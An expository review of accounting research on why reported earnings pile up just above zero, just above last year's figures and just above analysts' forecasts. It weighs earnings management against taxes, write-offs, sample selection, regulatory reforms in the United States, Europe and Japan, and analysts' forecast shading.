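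The groups sorted by sales allow a more direct test, since a company can have sales without a share price. In the upper three groups, the discontinuity was highly significant whether or not Burgstahler and Chuk included companies without prices. Most of it came from companies with prices, and including the others changed it little. In the group with the lowest sales, companies without prices were far more numerous near zero and had no discontinuity. A histogram in plain dollars gives that group most of the weight, so it will show a weaker discontinuity even if larger companies manage their earnings.

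### Two figures for the same company

Researchers can also deal with scaling and selection by comparing two earnings figures for the same company, only one of which its managers had reason to care about. Both figures come from the same sample, and researchers can divide both by the same measure of size. If a discontinuity appears only in the figure that mattered to managers, neither the sample nor the scaling can easily explain it.

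Jacob and Jorgensen (2007), in *Earnings management and accounting income aggregation*, used quarterly earnings to compare financial years with other twelve-month periods. For a company whose financial year ends in December, the other periods are the four quarters ending in March, June or September. Boards and lenders pay much less attention to the totals for those periods. Jacob and Jorgensen confirmed the discontinuities that Burgstahler and Dichev had found in earnings for the financial year, both at zero and at the previous year's earnings, but found none in the other twelve-month totals.

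Durtschi and Easton (2009), in a second paper also called *Earnings Management?*, examined which companies the data requirements had removed from Jacob and Jorgensen's sample. The requirements kept 37% of the companies with small profits but only 33% of those with small losses. If small profits and small losses had been equally common beforehand, this would leave 112 small profits for every 100 small losses.

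This bias is real and is in the direction Durtschi and Easton suspected, but it is small compared with the discontinuity that de la Rosa and Niebuhr measured in quarterly earnings, where the distribution was about twice as high just above zero as just below. It also doesn't explain why the financial year differs from the other twelve-month totals, since those come from the same companies. Missing data probably exaggerates the discontinuity in some samples, but there is no good evidence that it accounts for most of the effect.

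Jorgensen, Lee and Rock (2014), in *The shapes of scaled earnings histograms are not due to scaling*, used an even closer comparison, between two earnings-per-share figures for the same company and year. When a new accounting standard changed the calculation of earnings per share, companies restated their figures for earlier years. Managers could have aimed the original figure at a target, but they could hardly have aimed the restated one, because they had published the original accounts under a different rule.

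Jorgensen and his co-authors looked for three irregularities that earlier researchers had reported:

- Among profitable companies, earnings per share end in 0 or 5 cents too often and in 9 cents too rarely. Loss-making companies do not have this pattern.
- Declines of exactly one cent from the previous year are too rare.
- Among profitable companies, the unreported tenths of a cent fall between 5 and 9 too often, so the reported figure rounds up.

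They concluded that scaling and sample selection could not plausibly explain the evidence. The two figures describe the same company in the same year, and managers already report them per share, so researchers do not introduce the scaling.

The study is strong evidence that managers aim at particular figures, but weaker evidence about how many of them turn small losses into small profits, because none of the three irregularities is the discontinuity at zero earnings. One of them, the shortage of one-cent declines, is a gap just below another common threshold, zero change in earnings.

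### Taxes and write-offs

Beaver, McNichols and Nelson proposed a cause of the discontinuity that doesn't depend on how researchers handle the data. Tax brings a profitable company's reported earnings closer to zero, while a company that makes a loss may get little or nothing back. It can often set the loss against profits in other years, but if it may never earn enough profit to use it, accounting rules limit how much of the tax saving it can count now.

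If the furniture workshop earns $1,000 before tax and pays 35%, it reports a profit of $650. If it loses $1,000 and expects no tax benefit, it reports the whole loss. Taxed the same way, companies that earn up to $1,000 before tax report profits of up to $650, while those that lose up to $1,000 report losses of up to $1,000. The reported profits are therefore packed more tightly than the losses, even if no company has manipulated its earnings.

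A short formula gives the size of the effect. Let *t* be the tax rate on profits and *s* the rate at which losses earn a tax benefit, and suppose that earnings before tax are spread smoothly. The distribution of earnings after tax then jumps at zero by a factor of

(1 − *s*) ÷ (1 − *t*)

With a tax rate of 35% and no benefit for losses, the factor is 1.54. If losses earn a 15% tax benefit, it falls to 1.31. If the tax system treats profits and losses alike, it is 1 and there is no jump.

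Special items reduce the number of companies just below zero. These are large, unusual entries, such as the cost of closing a factory or a write-down of equipment that has lost its value. Companies have to record many falls in the value of their assets but usually can't record a rise until they sell, so special items are more often losses than gains. They are also more common in companies that are already doing badly. A company that would have reported a small loss therefore often reports a large one.

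The next table combines the two effects, starting with 200 companies in each interval. Companies pay 35% tax on profits and get no tax benefit from losses. One loss-making company in five also has a write-off, equally likely to be any size up to four intervals. For simplicity, profitable companies have no write-offs.

| Earnings relative to zero | Before tax and write-offs | After tax | After tax and write-offs |
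|---|---|---|---|
| −5 to −4 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| −4 to −3 | 200 | 200 | 195 |
| −3 to −2 | 200 | 200 | 185 |
| −2 to −1 | 200 | 200 | 175 |
| −1 to 0 | 200 | 200 | 165 |
| 0 to 1 | 200 | 308 | 308 |
| 1 to 2 | 200 | 308 | 308 |

Taxes alone produce a step, with more companies in every interval above zero. Write-offs add a dip, deepest just below zero. In a sample of 10,000 company-years, Burgstahler and Dichev's test would give standardized differences of −4.6 just below zero and +3.5 just above, both highly significant.

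More elaborate tests do not solve the problem. A smooth curve drawn across the step would run too high on the loss side and too low on the profit side, so a researcher would still find a gap below zero and a pile-up above it. McCrary's test measures the step itself, but it assumes that only manipulation could create it. That assumption fails if the tax system treats profits and losses differently.

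Beaver, McNichols and Nelson estimated that taxes and special items together account for about two-thirds of the discontinuity at zero. That would leave about a third for all other causes, including any efforts by managers to raise sales, cut spending or adjust other accruals. Burgstahler and Chuk's results for scaling and selection do not weaken this estimate, because after-tax earnings in dollars already reflect the effect of taxes.

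Managers have some control over taxes and special items. A company estimates how much future tax benefit it will get from past losses, and a more hopeful estimate raises this year's earnings. *Last-Chance Earnings Management* (Dhaliwal, Gleason and Mills, 2004) examines companies that use the tax expense to reach analysts' forecasts. Managers can also influence the timing of write-offs, and might delay one that would turn a small profit into a loss until a year when the company is making a loss anyway. A histogram of the results would then have fewer small losses because of both special items and earnings management.

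The two-thirds figure is therefore the share of the discontinuity that arises through two lines of the accounts. Part of that share has ordinary causes and part is probably manipulation, but the histogram can't separate the two. This objection has held up much better than the ones about scaling and missing companies.

### Business decisions and truthful accounts

Business decisions may also keep companies out of the range just below zero. In *Management by the Numbers*, Hemmer and Labro (2019) built a mathematical model in which nobody cares about reaching a threshold. Managers use unbiased accounts to choose which of the company's opportunities to pursue, report the resulting earnings truthfully, and use those earnings to guide their next decision.

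The resulting distribution of earnings is lopsided and can have more than one peak. It can also have a kink at zero and look much like Burgstahler and Dichev's histograms. In the model, losses don't last as long as profits, because managers use the information in past earnings to make the company more valuable.

As a rough illustration, suppose the furniture workshop's accounts show that it loses money on chairs and makes money on tables, so the owner stops making chairs and makes more tables. The decision is sensible whether or not anyone will look at the workshop's profit, but it changes which results are likely next year. If many owners respond to losses differently from profits, there is no reason to expect their later earnings to form a smooth curve through zero.

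Hemmer and Labro's result undermines the usual definition of the expected distribution, which takes unmanaged earnings to be smooth at zero. They show that truthful reporting could produce a discontinuity under certain assumptions, but not how much of the discontinuity in real accounts it explains. To measure that, researchers would need to know which decisions companies made in response to their accounts and what they would have earned otherwise.

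### Thresholds other than zero

Taxes change how closely profits cluster around zero, but they give companies no reason to avoid a small fall from last year's earnings. A company that earns $1.00 a share one year and $0.99 the next is profitable and pays tax in both years. The shortage of one-cent declines that Jorgensen and his co-authors examined must therefore have some other cause. Burgstahler and Chuk also found discontinuities where earnings per share reach multiples of ten cents, with a particularly strong one at $1.00, and neither taxes nor write-offs have any obvious connection to those figures.

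Jacob and Jorgensen's comparison is weaker evidence against the tax explanation than against scaling. A company's tax depends mainly on its profit or loss for the financial year, so taxes bunch that year's earnings around zero. The twelve months to June straddle two financial years and may combine a profit in one with a loss in the other. That would blur the tax effect and weaken the discontinuity even if nobody had managed earnings. Much the same is true of write-offs if companies tend to decide on them once they know how the financial year will turn out.

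Gilliam, Heflin and Paterson (2015), in *Evidence that the zero-earnings discontinuity has disappeared*, found that the discontinuity in American companies' reported earnings disappeared soon after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, and that the usual innocent explanations were not needed to account for either its existence or its disappearance. After the Act, researchers still divided earnings by market value and dropped incomplete records, and companies still paid tax on profits and closed product lines that lost money. Anyone who attributes most of the discontinuity to these causes therefore has to explain why they stopped producing it.

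Burgstahler and Chuk (2017) reviewed the evidence across different thresholds in *What Have We Learned About Earnings Management?* and concluded that earnings management was the simplest and most complete explanation for the discontinuities. Earnings management persuasively explains why discontinuities appear at so many figures that managers care about. It is less useful for estimating how much of the discontinuity at zero managers have caused, because a company's tax treatment also changes at zero. If taxes and honest write-offs produce even part of that discontinuity, a researcher who counts every surplus small profit as a disguised loss will overestimate how many companies manipulated their earnings.

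## Where the pile-up at zero faded and where it stayed

If the incentives to manage earnings change while the data and methods stay the same, a change in the discontinuity points to managers' behaviour. Burgstahler and Chuk used this reasoning against Durtschi and Easton. The reasoning works only if nothing else that affects the histogram changes at the same time, but in the United States many other things did.

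### The break in 2002

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in July 2002. The Act required executives to certify their company's accounts, with severe penalties for misstatements. Every year, they also had to assess the company's internal controls, the checks meant to keep errors and fraud out of its accounts, and an outside auditor had to evaluate that assessment. The Act also set up a public board to oversee auditors and stopped audit firms from selling many other services to the companies they audited.

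In the cost-benefit model, these rules raise the cost of moving earnings. If the cost of a move of *m* rises from *m*² to 4*m*² and the benefit of reaching the threshold stays at 4, the largest move worth making falls from 2 to 1, and half as many companies cross the threshold.

Gilliam and colleagues found a discontinuity at zero in every year but one from 1976 to 2002, and in no year from 2003 to 2012. Chardonnens and Wallmeier point out that the case for the Sarbanes-Oxley Act as the cause of the disappearance depends on the discontinuity being steady before the Act and lastingly absent afterwards.

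Enomoto and Yamaguchi (2017) report in *Discontinuities in earnings and earnings change distributions after J-SOX implementation* that the discontinuities at the previous year's earnings and at analysts' forecasts also shrank after the Act, though neither disappeared. Companies with at least three profitable years behind them still showed a discontinuity at zero. A company with a long record of profits has more to lose from a first loss, so it may have kept managing its earnings when others no longer found it worthwhile.

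Gilliam and colleagues were cautious about why the pile-up faded. They noted that Enron collapsed in 2001, and that in 2003 audit firms came under the new oversight board and regulators reached a settlement with the big investment banks. Yearly data cannot separate the effects of events that close together.

### Companies without revenue

Chardonnens and colleagues found another complication in 161,072 American company-years from 1987 to 2019. In the late 1990s, many companies with almost no sales joined the stock market, including internet companies and companies researching new drugs. They made losses, but during the dotcom boom those losses were often tiny compared with the companies' market values. If a company with no revenue spends $4 million a year and has a market value of $1 billion, its loss is 0.4% of market value, which puts it in the first interval below zero. At a market value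 of $40 million, the same loss would be 10%, far from the threshold.

These newcomers partly filled the gap, although no established company had changed its behaviour. Companies with sales below $2 million made up 6.9% of the sample in 1995 and 15.7% in 2003. When Chardonnens and colleagues included them and used intervals of 1.5% of market value, they reproduced Gilliam and colleagues' pattern of a large discontinuity up to 2002 and none in 2003. Without these companies, the decline was more gradual. The table averages their yearly figures for companies with sales above $2 million.

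| Years | Small losses missing (0.5% intervals) | Excess small profits (0.5% intervals) | Small losses missing (1.5% intervals) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987–1994 | 52% | 33% | 32% |
| 1995–2002 | 32% | 16% | 19% |
| 2003–2010 | 16% | 5% | 8% |
| 2011–2019 | 9% | 1% | 8% |

With the wider intervals, the share of expected small losses that were missing still fell sharply after the Act, from 23% in 2002 to zero in 2003. But 2002 was an unusual year. The share averaged 13% from 1999 to 2001 and 10% from 2004 to 2006, so most of the decline had taken place by 1999. With the narrower intervals, the average fell from 21% to 8% between the same periods, so the Act could have had a larger effect.

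Two other checks support a gradual decline. Chardonnens and colleagues found the same decline when they followed only companies that were in the data in 2002, so that new listings could not affect the result. They also divided earnings by total assets, which avoids the dotcom problem because a company without sales usually loses a lot compared with its assets. With the wider intervals, the discontinuity shrank over the whole period without a noticeable break.

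The discontinuity may not have vanished completely. With the wider intervals, the shortage of small losses was still statistically significant in six of the 17 years after 2002. Chance alone would have produced about one such year.

The newcomers weaken the case that the Act caused the decline much more than they weaken the case for earnings management. The sample changed around 2002, although the before-and-after comparison assumes it did not. But the discontinuity also faded among companies with substantial sales, even though researchers scaled their earnings the same way throughout. The federal tax rate on large companies' profits stayed at 34% or 35% from 1988 to 2017, so taxes don't easily explain the decline either. If taxes and write-offs had accounted for two-thirds of the discontinuity, more of it should have remained.

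### Listing rules, regulators and lenders

Chardonnens and colleagues think the New York Stock Exchange may have started the decline by relaxing its listing rules. Before 1995, positive income was an important condition for staying listed. From 1995, a company could report losses and stay listed if its revenue, market value and operating cash flow were high enough. In 1999 the exchange relaxed the rule again, so that a loss-making company had to meet only fairly low size requirements. The accounting researcher Patricia Dechow and her co-authors had already argued in 2003 that this shift dramatically changed the distribution of earnings on the exchange.

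The timing of the new rules fits the first large fall in the table. In the cost-benefit model, the new rules reduce the benefit of reaching zero, whereas the Act raises the cost of moving earnings. Either change shrinks the maximum move, so both could produce the same histogram. If the new rules explain the fall, managers had still been moving earnings to reach zero and stopped because reaching it mattered less.

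Relaxed listing rules could also change the histogram without changing anyone's behaviour, because companies that the exchange would once have removed for making losses now stay in the data. The rules applied directly only to companies on one exchange. Chardonnens and colleagues suggest that investors and analysts elsewhere may also have become more tolerant of small losses, but they did not compare companies on different exchanges and say they cannot clearly determine the cause.

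Kerstein and Rai (2018), in *Reexamination of earnings management before and after SOX*, point instead to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which issued two bulletins on accounting practice in late 1999. One warned companies and auditors that even a small misstatement can be material if, for example, it turns a loss into a profit. Companies could therefore no longer defend the adjustments that produce a discontinuity simply by saying they were small. Kerstein and Rai found that the discontinuity in quarterly earnings fell significantly in 2000, with only mixed evidence that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act reduced it further.

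The annual figures offer limited support. In the narrower intervals, the share of missing small losses dropped to 7% in 2000 but was back at 32% in 2001 and 41% in 2002. If the bulletins had a lasting effect, the share should not have rebounded so quickly, although a single year's figure for one narrow interval is very noisy.

*Evidence that financing decisions contributed to the zero-earnings discontinuity* (Makarem, Liu and Chen, 2023) attributes both the discontinuity and its disappearance to borrowing. Before 2002, companies with small profits paid interest equal to 4.9% of their market value, about one percentage point more than companies with small losses. After 2002, both groups paid about 2.2%. Makarem and colleagues suggest that lenders used to offer better terms to companies that expected a profit. Those companies borrowed more, and the extra interest lowered their earnings towards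 zero. After the Act made accounts more transparent, lenders treated the two groups alike.

Their main evidence is that the discontinuity before 2002 disappears when they add interest back to earnings. But adding back interest would scatter a pile-up at zero even if managers had created it by targeting earnings after interest. For example, if two companies manage their earnings to reach a profit of $1 after paying interest of $5 and $20, their earnings before interest are $6 and $21.

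### Europe after similar reforms

Other countries copied parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act at different times, which lets researchers separate the law's effects from those of other events in America around 2002. The European Union adopted a directive on audits in 2006, and member states had to apply it by June 2008. It required public oversight of auditors and made listed companies set up audit committees. Further rules, in force from June 2016, made companies change their audit firm after at most ten years and barred auditors from selling them most other services.

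The discontinuity persisted in Europe after it had faded in America, although Chardonnens and Wallmeier had expected it to fade in Europe too. They compared 50,625 European company-years with 65,052 American ones from 1988 to 2019, excluding very small companies and those with hardly any sales. In Europe, an average of 37% of the expected losses were missing from the interval just below zero, and 28% from an interval three times as wide. With the wider interval, the shortage was significant in every year. In the American data, the discontinuity had disappeared by about 2007 at the latest. The contrast remained when they matched companies by industry and market value.

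They also tested for a sudden shift when each reform took effect, after allowing for a steady trend. In Europe in 2008, the gap widened by an estimated half a percentage point, give or take about nine points, which is precise enough to rule out the sudden disappearance of a 28% gap. In America after 2002, the gap shrank by an estimated five points, give or take about 13. That estimate is consistent both with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act having no effect and with it removing more than half of the initial 27% gap.

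Unlike the Act, European rules did not require executives to personally certify the accounts or managers to test and report on internal controls every year. If those requirements were the provisions that worked, the Act could have reduced earnings management in America while its European counterpart failed.

Companies in Europe may also gain more from avoiding a loss. Chardonnens and Wallmeier found that the gap was about twice as large in countries with a code law tradition, such as France and Germany, as in common law countries. It was also larger in countries that score high on uncertainty avoidance, a survey measure of how uncomfortable a society is with ambiguity. Before the reforms, a country scoring 25 points higher was missing about ten percentage points more of its expected small losses. The reforms left these relationships almost unchanged.

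The cultural explanation is hard to test with 15 countries, of which only the United States and the United Kingdom counted as common law. Countries whose accounting follows the French tradition also tend to score high on uncertainty avoidance, while those with British or Scandinavian traditions score low, so a cultural habit and an old accounting rule would produce similar patterns in the data.

### Japan's two thresholds

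Japan's version of the Act applied to financial years starting in April 2008. Enomoto and Yamaguchi studied 28,804 company-years from 2000 to 2013 and examined two thresholds separately, zero earnings and the previous year's earnings.

| Standardized difference | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| Just below zero earnings | −11.70 | −8.93 |
| Just above zero earnings | +6.33 | +4.01 |
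| Just below last year's earnings | −2.71 | +0.02 |
| Just above last year's earnings | +5.78 | +1.25 |

The statistics for zero earnings are weaker after the reform, at least partly because the second period covers five years and the first covers nine. If companies were spread evenly over the years, the smaller sample alone would change the statistic from −11.70 to about −8.7, so the gap below zero hardly changed. There were significantly fewer small losses than expected in each of the 14 years. The discontinuity at the previous year's earnings, however, almost disappeared, and the smaller sample explains only a small part of that change.

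Before the reform, the discontinuity at last year's earnings came mainly from companies that had raised their earnings for at least three years in a row. The global financial crisis struck in the reform's first year and must have ended many of these runs. Enomoto and Yamaguchi got similar results when they excluded that year, but companies whose runs had just ended would also have had less reason to avoid a decline in the following years. The reform may therefore have contributed less to the fading of the discontinuity than the timing suggests.

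A law that only makes manipulation harder or riskier should weaken both discontinuities, so the difference between them has to come from what companies gain at each threshold. Enomoto and Yamaguchi mention that Japanese companies depend heavily on banks, which may judge them by whether they make a profit. Japanese tax rules also tie taxable income closely to the published accounts, so a profitable company has a reason to push its earnings down towards zero without reporting a loss. Some of the pile-up may come from companies that started well above the threshold.

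The Japanese law was also milder. It required auditors to check only the managers' own assessment of internal controls, while the American rules required them to give an opinion on the controls themselves. Like the European evidence, the Japanese result could reflect either a weaker law or stronger reasons to avoid a loss.

### Audited years and unaudited quarters

Comparing annual and quarterly earnings within American companies avoids many of these national differences. Auditors examine annual accounts in full but give quarterly accounts only a limited review. If the Act worked mainly through better audits, it should have reduced the discontinuity less in quarterly earnings than in annual ones.

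*Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings (2025)* tests this on 829,664 quarterly and 222,611 annual results from 1980 to 2020. The quarterly discontinuity persisted after the Act and shrank less than the annual one. Changes in earnings showed the same pattern. Investors' attitudes to losses are unlikely to explain the difference, because the quarterly and annual results come from the same companies, with largely the same investors.

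However, the quarterly sample is nearly four times as large, which makes a small remaining discontinuity easier to detect. The researchers report that the test statistics before the Act were about twice as large for quarterly earnings, and take this as a sign of a larger discontinuity. But the extra observations alone would almost double the statistics. The listing rules may also explain the difference between annual and quarterly earnings. If the exchange judged companies by annual income, relaxing its rules would have affected annual earnings more than quarterly ones.

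### Investors who dislike losses

Where the discontinuity persists, it is unclear why managers go to the trouble of reaching zero. Investors can see the histogram too, and should know that some small profits are disguised losses. De la Rosa and Niebuhr found that share prices responded less to earnings news when reported earnings were just above zero, as if investors trusted those figures less. They also found no jump in the response at zero itself.

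De la Rosa and Niebuhr offer a model to explain why managers keep managing earnings even though investors expect it. In the model, investors are loss averse, meaning that a loss hurts them more than an equal gain pleases them. Managers with slightly different true earnings report similar figures near the threshold, so investors cannot tell which companies really made a profit and discount all of them a little. A manager who honestly reported a small loss would do worse still, because investors would assume that a healthier company would have reached zero.

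In de la Rosa and Niebuhr's model, the discontinuity grows with investors' loss aversion. To match the gap in quarterly American earnings, losses must weigh a little over twice as heavily as gains, close to what the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman estimated in 1992. The agreement is suggestive, but de la Rosa and Niebuhr calculated the figure by assuming that their model explains the whole gap. If taxes produced part of it, the true figure would be lower.

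In *The Upside of Loss Aversion*, Neel (2025) tested the idea across 49 countries with available measures of loss aversion. Earnings showed a significant discontinuity at zero only in the countries with high loss aversion. The share price penalty for missing zero also rose with loss aversion. That penalty gives managers a more direct reason to avoid losses than de la Rosa and Niebuhr found in America, and may help explain why the threshold matters more in some countries.

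Neel also found that companies in more loss-averse countries avoided losses more through better business performance, while those in less loss-averse countries relied more on opportunistic reporting. A large pile-up may therefore partly reflect managers who worked harder to make a profit, so a country's discontinuity is a poor measure of how misleading its accounts are.

Loss aversion explains differences between countries better than it explains the decline in America. To explain the decline, this basic reaction to losses would have had to weaken greatly within about 15 years, and there is no evidence that it did.

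### Less earnings management or a different kind

A histogram of earnings reflects every method that managers use. If the Act had only pushed managers from accounting estimates to business decisions, such as cutting research or overproducing, they would still have turned small losses into small profits. The American studies that Enomoto and Yamaguchi cite found such a switch. It cannot by itself explain why the discontinuity faded, though it might have blurred the discontinuity. A manager can adjust an allowance after the year ends, when the other figures are known, but has to cut advertising before then and may miss or overshoot the threshold.

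*Earnings Management in the Aftermath of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity Disappearance* covers 23,524 American company-years from 2002 to 2011, a period in which the researchers found no obvious discontinuity. Companies on both sides of zero had unusually high production costs and unusually low spending on items such as research and advertising, which are signs that managers were pushing earnings up. The researchers suggest another possible explanation for the missing discontinuity. Investors may have become suspicious of companies that only just made a profit, and some managers with larger losses may then have raised their earnings to just below zero, where they attracted less attention, filling the gap that used to appear there.

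If so, the discontinuity could disappear while earnings management continued. But the evidence for this is weak. Dechow and her co-authors had already found in 2003, when the discontinuity was still large, that companies with small losses and small profits had similar discretionary accruals, so that similarity cannot easily explain the later decline. Companies near zero are also less profitable than most, and the statistical models may misclassify poor performance as manipulation. The result for one measure, cash flow, was the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

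The finance chiefs Dichev and colleagues surveyed in late 2011 still thought that almost a fifth of public companies misrepresented their earnings in any given year. Most earnings are far from zero, so managers could have largely stopped disguising small losses without changing that figure much. Managers also had other targets, including analysts' forecasts, where a discontinuity remained after the Act.

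## Pile-ups at analysts' forecasts

The analysts' forecast can change until the day a company reports its earnings, whereas the zero threshold is fixed and the company can hardly change last year's earnings after publishing them. Analysts at banks and brokerages estimate a company's earnings per share, and data firms average these estimates into a consensus. The earnings surprise is reported earnings per share minus the consensus, so a company that earns 51 cents a share when analysts expected 50 has a surprise of one cent.

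Degeorge and colleagues pointed out that managers may adjust earnings in response to analysts' forecasts. Managers may also try to influence the forecasts themselves. Degeorge and colleagues retell a 1997 magazine story in which Bill Gates and Microsoft's finance chief described the company's future in bleak terms at a meeting with analysts, then congratulated each other on having lowered expectations.

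### Three routes to the same surprise

Suppose a listed furniture maker has 10 million shares and will earn 49 cents a share if its managers do nothing unusual. Analysts expect 50 cents, so the company would miss the forecast by a cent.

The managers could cut the allowance for unpaid bills by $200,000, which would lift earnings by two cents to 51, ignoring tax. They could instead leave the accounts alone and hint that orders are slowing, so that analysts lower their estimates to 48 cents. Or the managers could do nothing, and the analysts, who still expect 50 cents, might publish a forecast of 48 to stay on good terms with the company.

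| Cents per share | Managers raise earnings | Managers talk the forecast down | Analysts shade the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| What analysts believe | 50 | 48 | 50 |
| Published forecast | 50 | 48 | 48 |
| Unmanaged earnings | 49 | 49 | 49 |
| Reported earnings | 51 | 49 | 49 |
| Earnings surprise | +1 | +1 | +1 |

In all three cases, the company moves from just below zero to just above it in a histogram of earnings surprises, but only cutting the allowance counts as earnings management. Talking the forecast down may mislead investors for a few weeks, but it doesn't change the accounts.

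Analysts have reason to set their forecasts low, because they want access to managers, and managers like forecasts they can beat. Researchers have found that analysts who are slightly pessimistic shortly before results come out tend to make more accurate forecasts later and have better careers. Analysts and managers still often talk privately, although an American rule in force since 2000 bars companies from giving selected analysts important news before everyone else.

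The average forecast error doesn't reveal this shading. In the quarterly data that Degeorge and colleagues studied, earnings fell short of forecasts by an average of 5.43 cents, which makes analysts look too optimistic, but the median surprise was zero. If nine companies beat their forecasts by a cent and a tenth misses by 60 cents, the average surprise is −5.1 cents. In *Biased forecasts or biased earnings?*, Abarbanell and Lehavy showed that imbalances among the extreme errors and among the small ones can exaggerate or hide evidence of analysts' bias.

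### Which threshold matters most

Degeorge and colleagues also tried to rank the three thresholds. For each threshold, they drew separate histograms for companies that had met or missed each of the other two. The discontinuity at zero earnings appeared in every case. The discontinuity at last year's earnings disappeared among companies that made a loss, and the one at analysts' forecasts disappeared among companies that made a loss or earned less than the year before. They concluded that executives care first about making a profit, then about matching last year's earnings, and then about meeting the forecast.

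The ranking did not last. In *Why Are Earnings Kinky?*, Dechow, Richardson and Tuna (2003) compared the number of companies just above each threshold with the number just below it, year by year. They counted profits and losses of up to 1% of market value for the zero-earnings threshold, and results one or two cents either side for the other two.

| Companies just above for each one just below | 1990 | 1993 | 1997 | 2000 |
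|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero earnings | 2.78 | 2.79 | 2.27 | 1.31 |
| Last year's earnings | 2.06 | 1.56 | 1.36 | 1.24 |
| Analysts' forecast | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.94 | 1.88 |

The ratio at forecasts jumped from 1.09 in 1993 to 1.50 in 1994 and reached 1.98 by 2001, while the other two ratios fell. *A Temporal Analysis of Quarterly Earnings Thresholds* (Brown and Caylor, 2005) found a similar change in quarterly results from 1985 to 2002. Since the mid-1990s, but not before, managers seemed to avoid missing a forecast more than they avoided a loss or a fall in earnings. Degeorge and colleagues' data ended in 1996, so their ranking mostly reflects the years before this change.

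The levels in the table are harder to compare than the trends, because each threshold would have a different ratio even if nobody aimed at it. The figures are also consistent with part of the original ranking. Most companies that just beat a forecast are profitable, so forecasts could have become the most important target overall while mattering little to loss-making companies.

These rankings also assume that the size of a pile-up measures managers' priorities. But if analysts began shading their forecasts more in the 1990s, the pile-up at forecasts would have grown even if managers cared no more about meeting forecasts than before. Graham and colleagues avoided this problem by surveying executives directly, and last year's earnings ranked ahead of the forecast.

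The discontinuity at analysts' forecasts that remained after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act was larger in quarterly results than in annual ones, according to 339,500 quarterly and 138,160 annual forecast errors from 1983 to 2020. *Prevalence of the Zero-Earnings Discontinuity in Quarterly Reported Earnings* reported this difference. Weaker checks on quarterly accounts might explain it, but the Act's rules on audits and internal controls did little to stop managers from persuading analysts to lower their forecasts, or analysts from publishing low ones.

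### How much of the asymmetry comes from analysts

Barth, Landsman and colleagues (2024), in *Are Analyst Forecast Errors Really Kinky?*, attribute about 66% of the asymmetry between small beats and small misses to analysts. The researchers infer what analysts really think from what they publish alongside their earnings forecasts, which often includes a target price for the shares and a recommendation to buy, hold or sell. An analyst with good news about a company can put some of it into the forecast and express the rest by raising the target price or the recommendation, a practice the researchers call bundling.

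Suppose an analyst who had forecast 47 cents for the furniture maker now expects 50. The analyst raises the forecast only to 48 and lifts the target price from $20 to $22. Investors learn that the outlook has improved, but the company still has a forecast it can beat. When it reports 49 cents, it beats the forecast by one cent, a positive surprise that a careful reader of the analyst's report could have predicted.

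An earlier version of the research, *Analyst Forecast Bundling Intensity and Earnings Surprise* (2024), describes how to measure this. It scores each company by how often revisions to its earnings forecasts come with changes in the target price or recommendation in the same direction. The researchers estimate how earnings surprises vary with this bundling in each industry and year. They use those estimates to predict surprises in separate data, so that the method doesn't simply fit the pattern it is supposed to explain. They then subtract the predicted surprise from the actual one. If the furniture maker's bundling predicts a surprise of one cent, its reported surprise of one cent becomes zero.

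The correction reduced the number of small positive surprises for every small negative one from 2.43 to 1.49. If the ratio would naturally be 1, the excess fell by 66%, from 1.43 to 0.49. The percentage depends on how the asymmetry is measured. Positive surprises fell from 71% to 60% of all small surprises, so their excess over an even split fell by only 53%. By either measure, analysts account for a large part of the asymmetry.

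The correction may also blur the pile-up simply because it is imprecise. Subtracting discretionary accruals can do the same at zero earnings, where Dechow and colleagues made the discontinuity disappear by subtracting random numbers with the same spread as their accrual estimates. Unlike random numbers, bundling predicts surprises both for individual reports and for companies' quarterly results, so Barth and colleagues have better grounds for their correction. But errors in the correction could still account for some of the fall in the ratio.

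It's also unclear how much of the bias is deliberate. Analysts might be slow to revise their forecasts because they are cautious. Bundling increases when the economy is uncertain, which is when a bold forecast is most likely to embarrass an analyst. But caution alone should make analysts hold back both good and bad news, producing extra misses as well as extra beats. For withheld news to explain a surplus of small beats, analysts must hold back good news more often than bad, or hold back more of it. The earlier version of the research argues that they do so to please managers, and reports that companies with high bundling scores are more likely to barely meet or beat the forecast.

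The remaining ratio of 1.49 doesn't measure earnings management either, because it may include the effects of guidance, which is what companies tell analysts about their likely results, and of shading by analysts who don't change anything else in their reports. Managers may be responsible for some of the 66%, if analysts publish low forecasts because managers have encouraged them to.

The pile-up would not necessarily shrink by two-thirds if analysts published exactly what they believed. Barth and colleagues found that companies with more bundling rely less on discretionary accruals to reach forecasts. Managers who can count on a low forecast have less need to adjust the accounts. If analysts stopped publishing low forecasts, some of those managers might raise reported earnings instead and still beat the forecast by one cent.

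### Predictable earnings are easier to shade

Analysts can arrange a small beat only if they have a good idea of what the company will earn. Suppose an analyst expects earnings of 20 cents but publishes a forecast of 19. If actual earnings will almost certainly be between 18 and 22 cents, lowering the forecast by one cent makes a small beat likely. If they could be anywhere from zero to 40 cents, one cent hardly matters, and a reduction large enough to matter would make the analyst look incompetent.

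The next table shows this calculation for a case in which nobody manages earnings. It assumes that earnings follow a bell-shaped distribution around 20 cents and that surprises are rounded to the nearest cent.

| Standard deviation of earnings | Beats by 1 or 2 cents | Misses by 1 or 2 cents | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cent | 62% | 7% | 9.4 |
| 2 cents | 37% | 19% | 2.0 |
| 10 cents | 8% | 8% | 1.0 |

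If analysts shade their forecasts down by one cent and surprises have a standard deviation of two cents, small beats will be twice as common as small misses. The distribution of surprises is still a smooth curve, with its peak at one cent and no break at zero. A ratio of small beats to small misses well above 1 is therefore weaker evidence of manipulation than a discontinuity. The two are hard to tell apart in practice because companies report earnings per share in whole cents, which makes a steep slope look much like a jump.

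Researchers tested the idea on 118,730 quarterly results of American companies from 1993 to 2013, using disagreement among analysts as a measure of uncertainty. Among results that missed or beat the forecast by one or two cents, 67.5% were beats. Analysts' forecasts were about 50% more spread out before these small misses than before the small beats. In the fifth of results where analysts disagreed most, small misses were more common than small beats.

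The relationship held after the researchers controlled for company size, growth, recent share price performance and several other differences. Moving from the 75th to the 25th percentile of disagreement raised the probability of a surprise of zero or one cent from 14.0% to 34.6%. Part of that increase is automatic, because predictable earnings produce smaller errors in both directions. Comparing small beats with small misses avoids most of this problem, and in that comparison the same move raised the probability of a beat by 28.7%.

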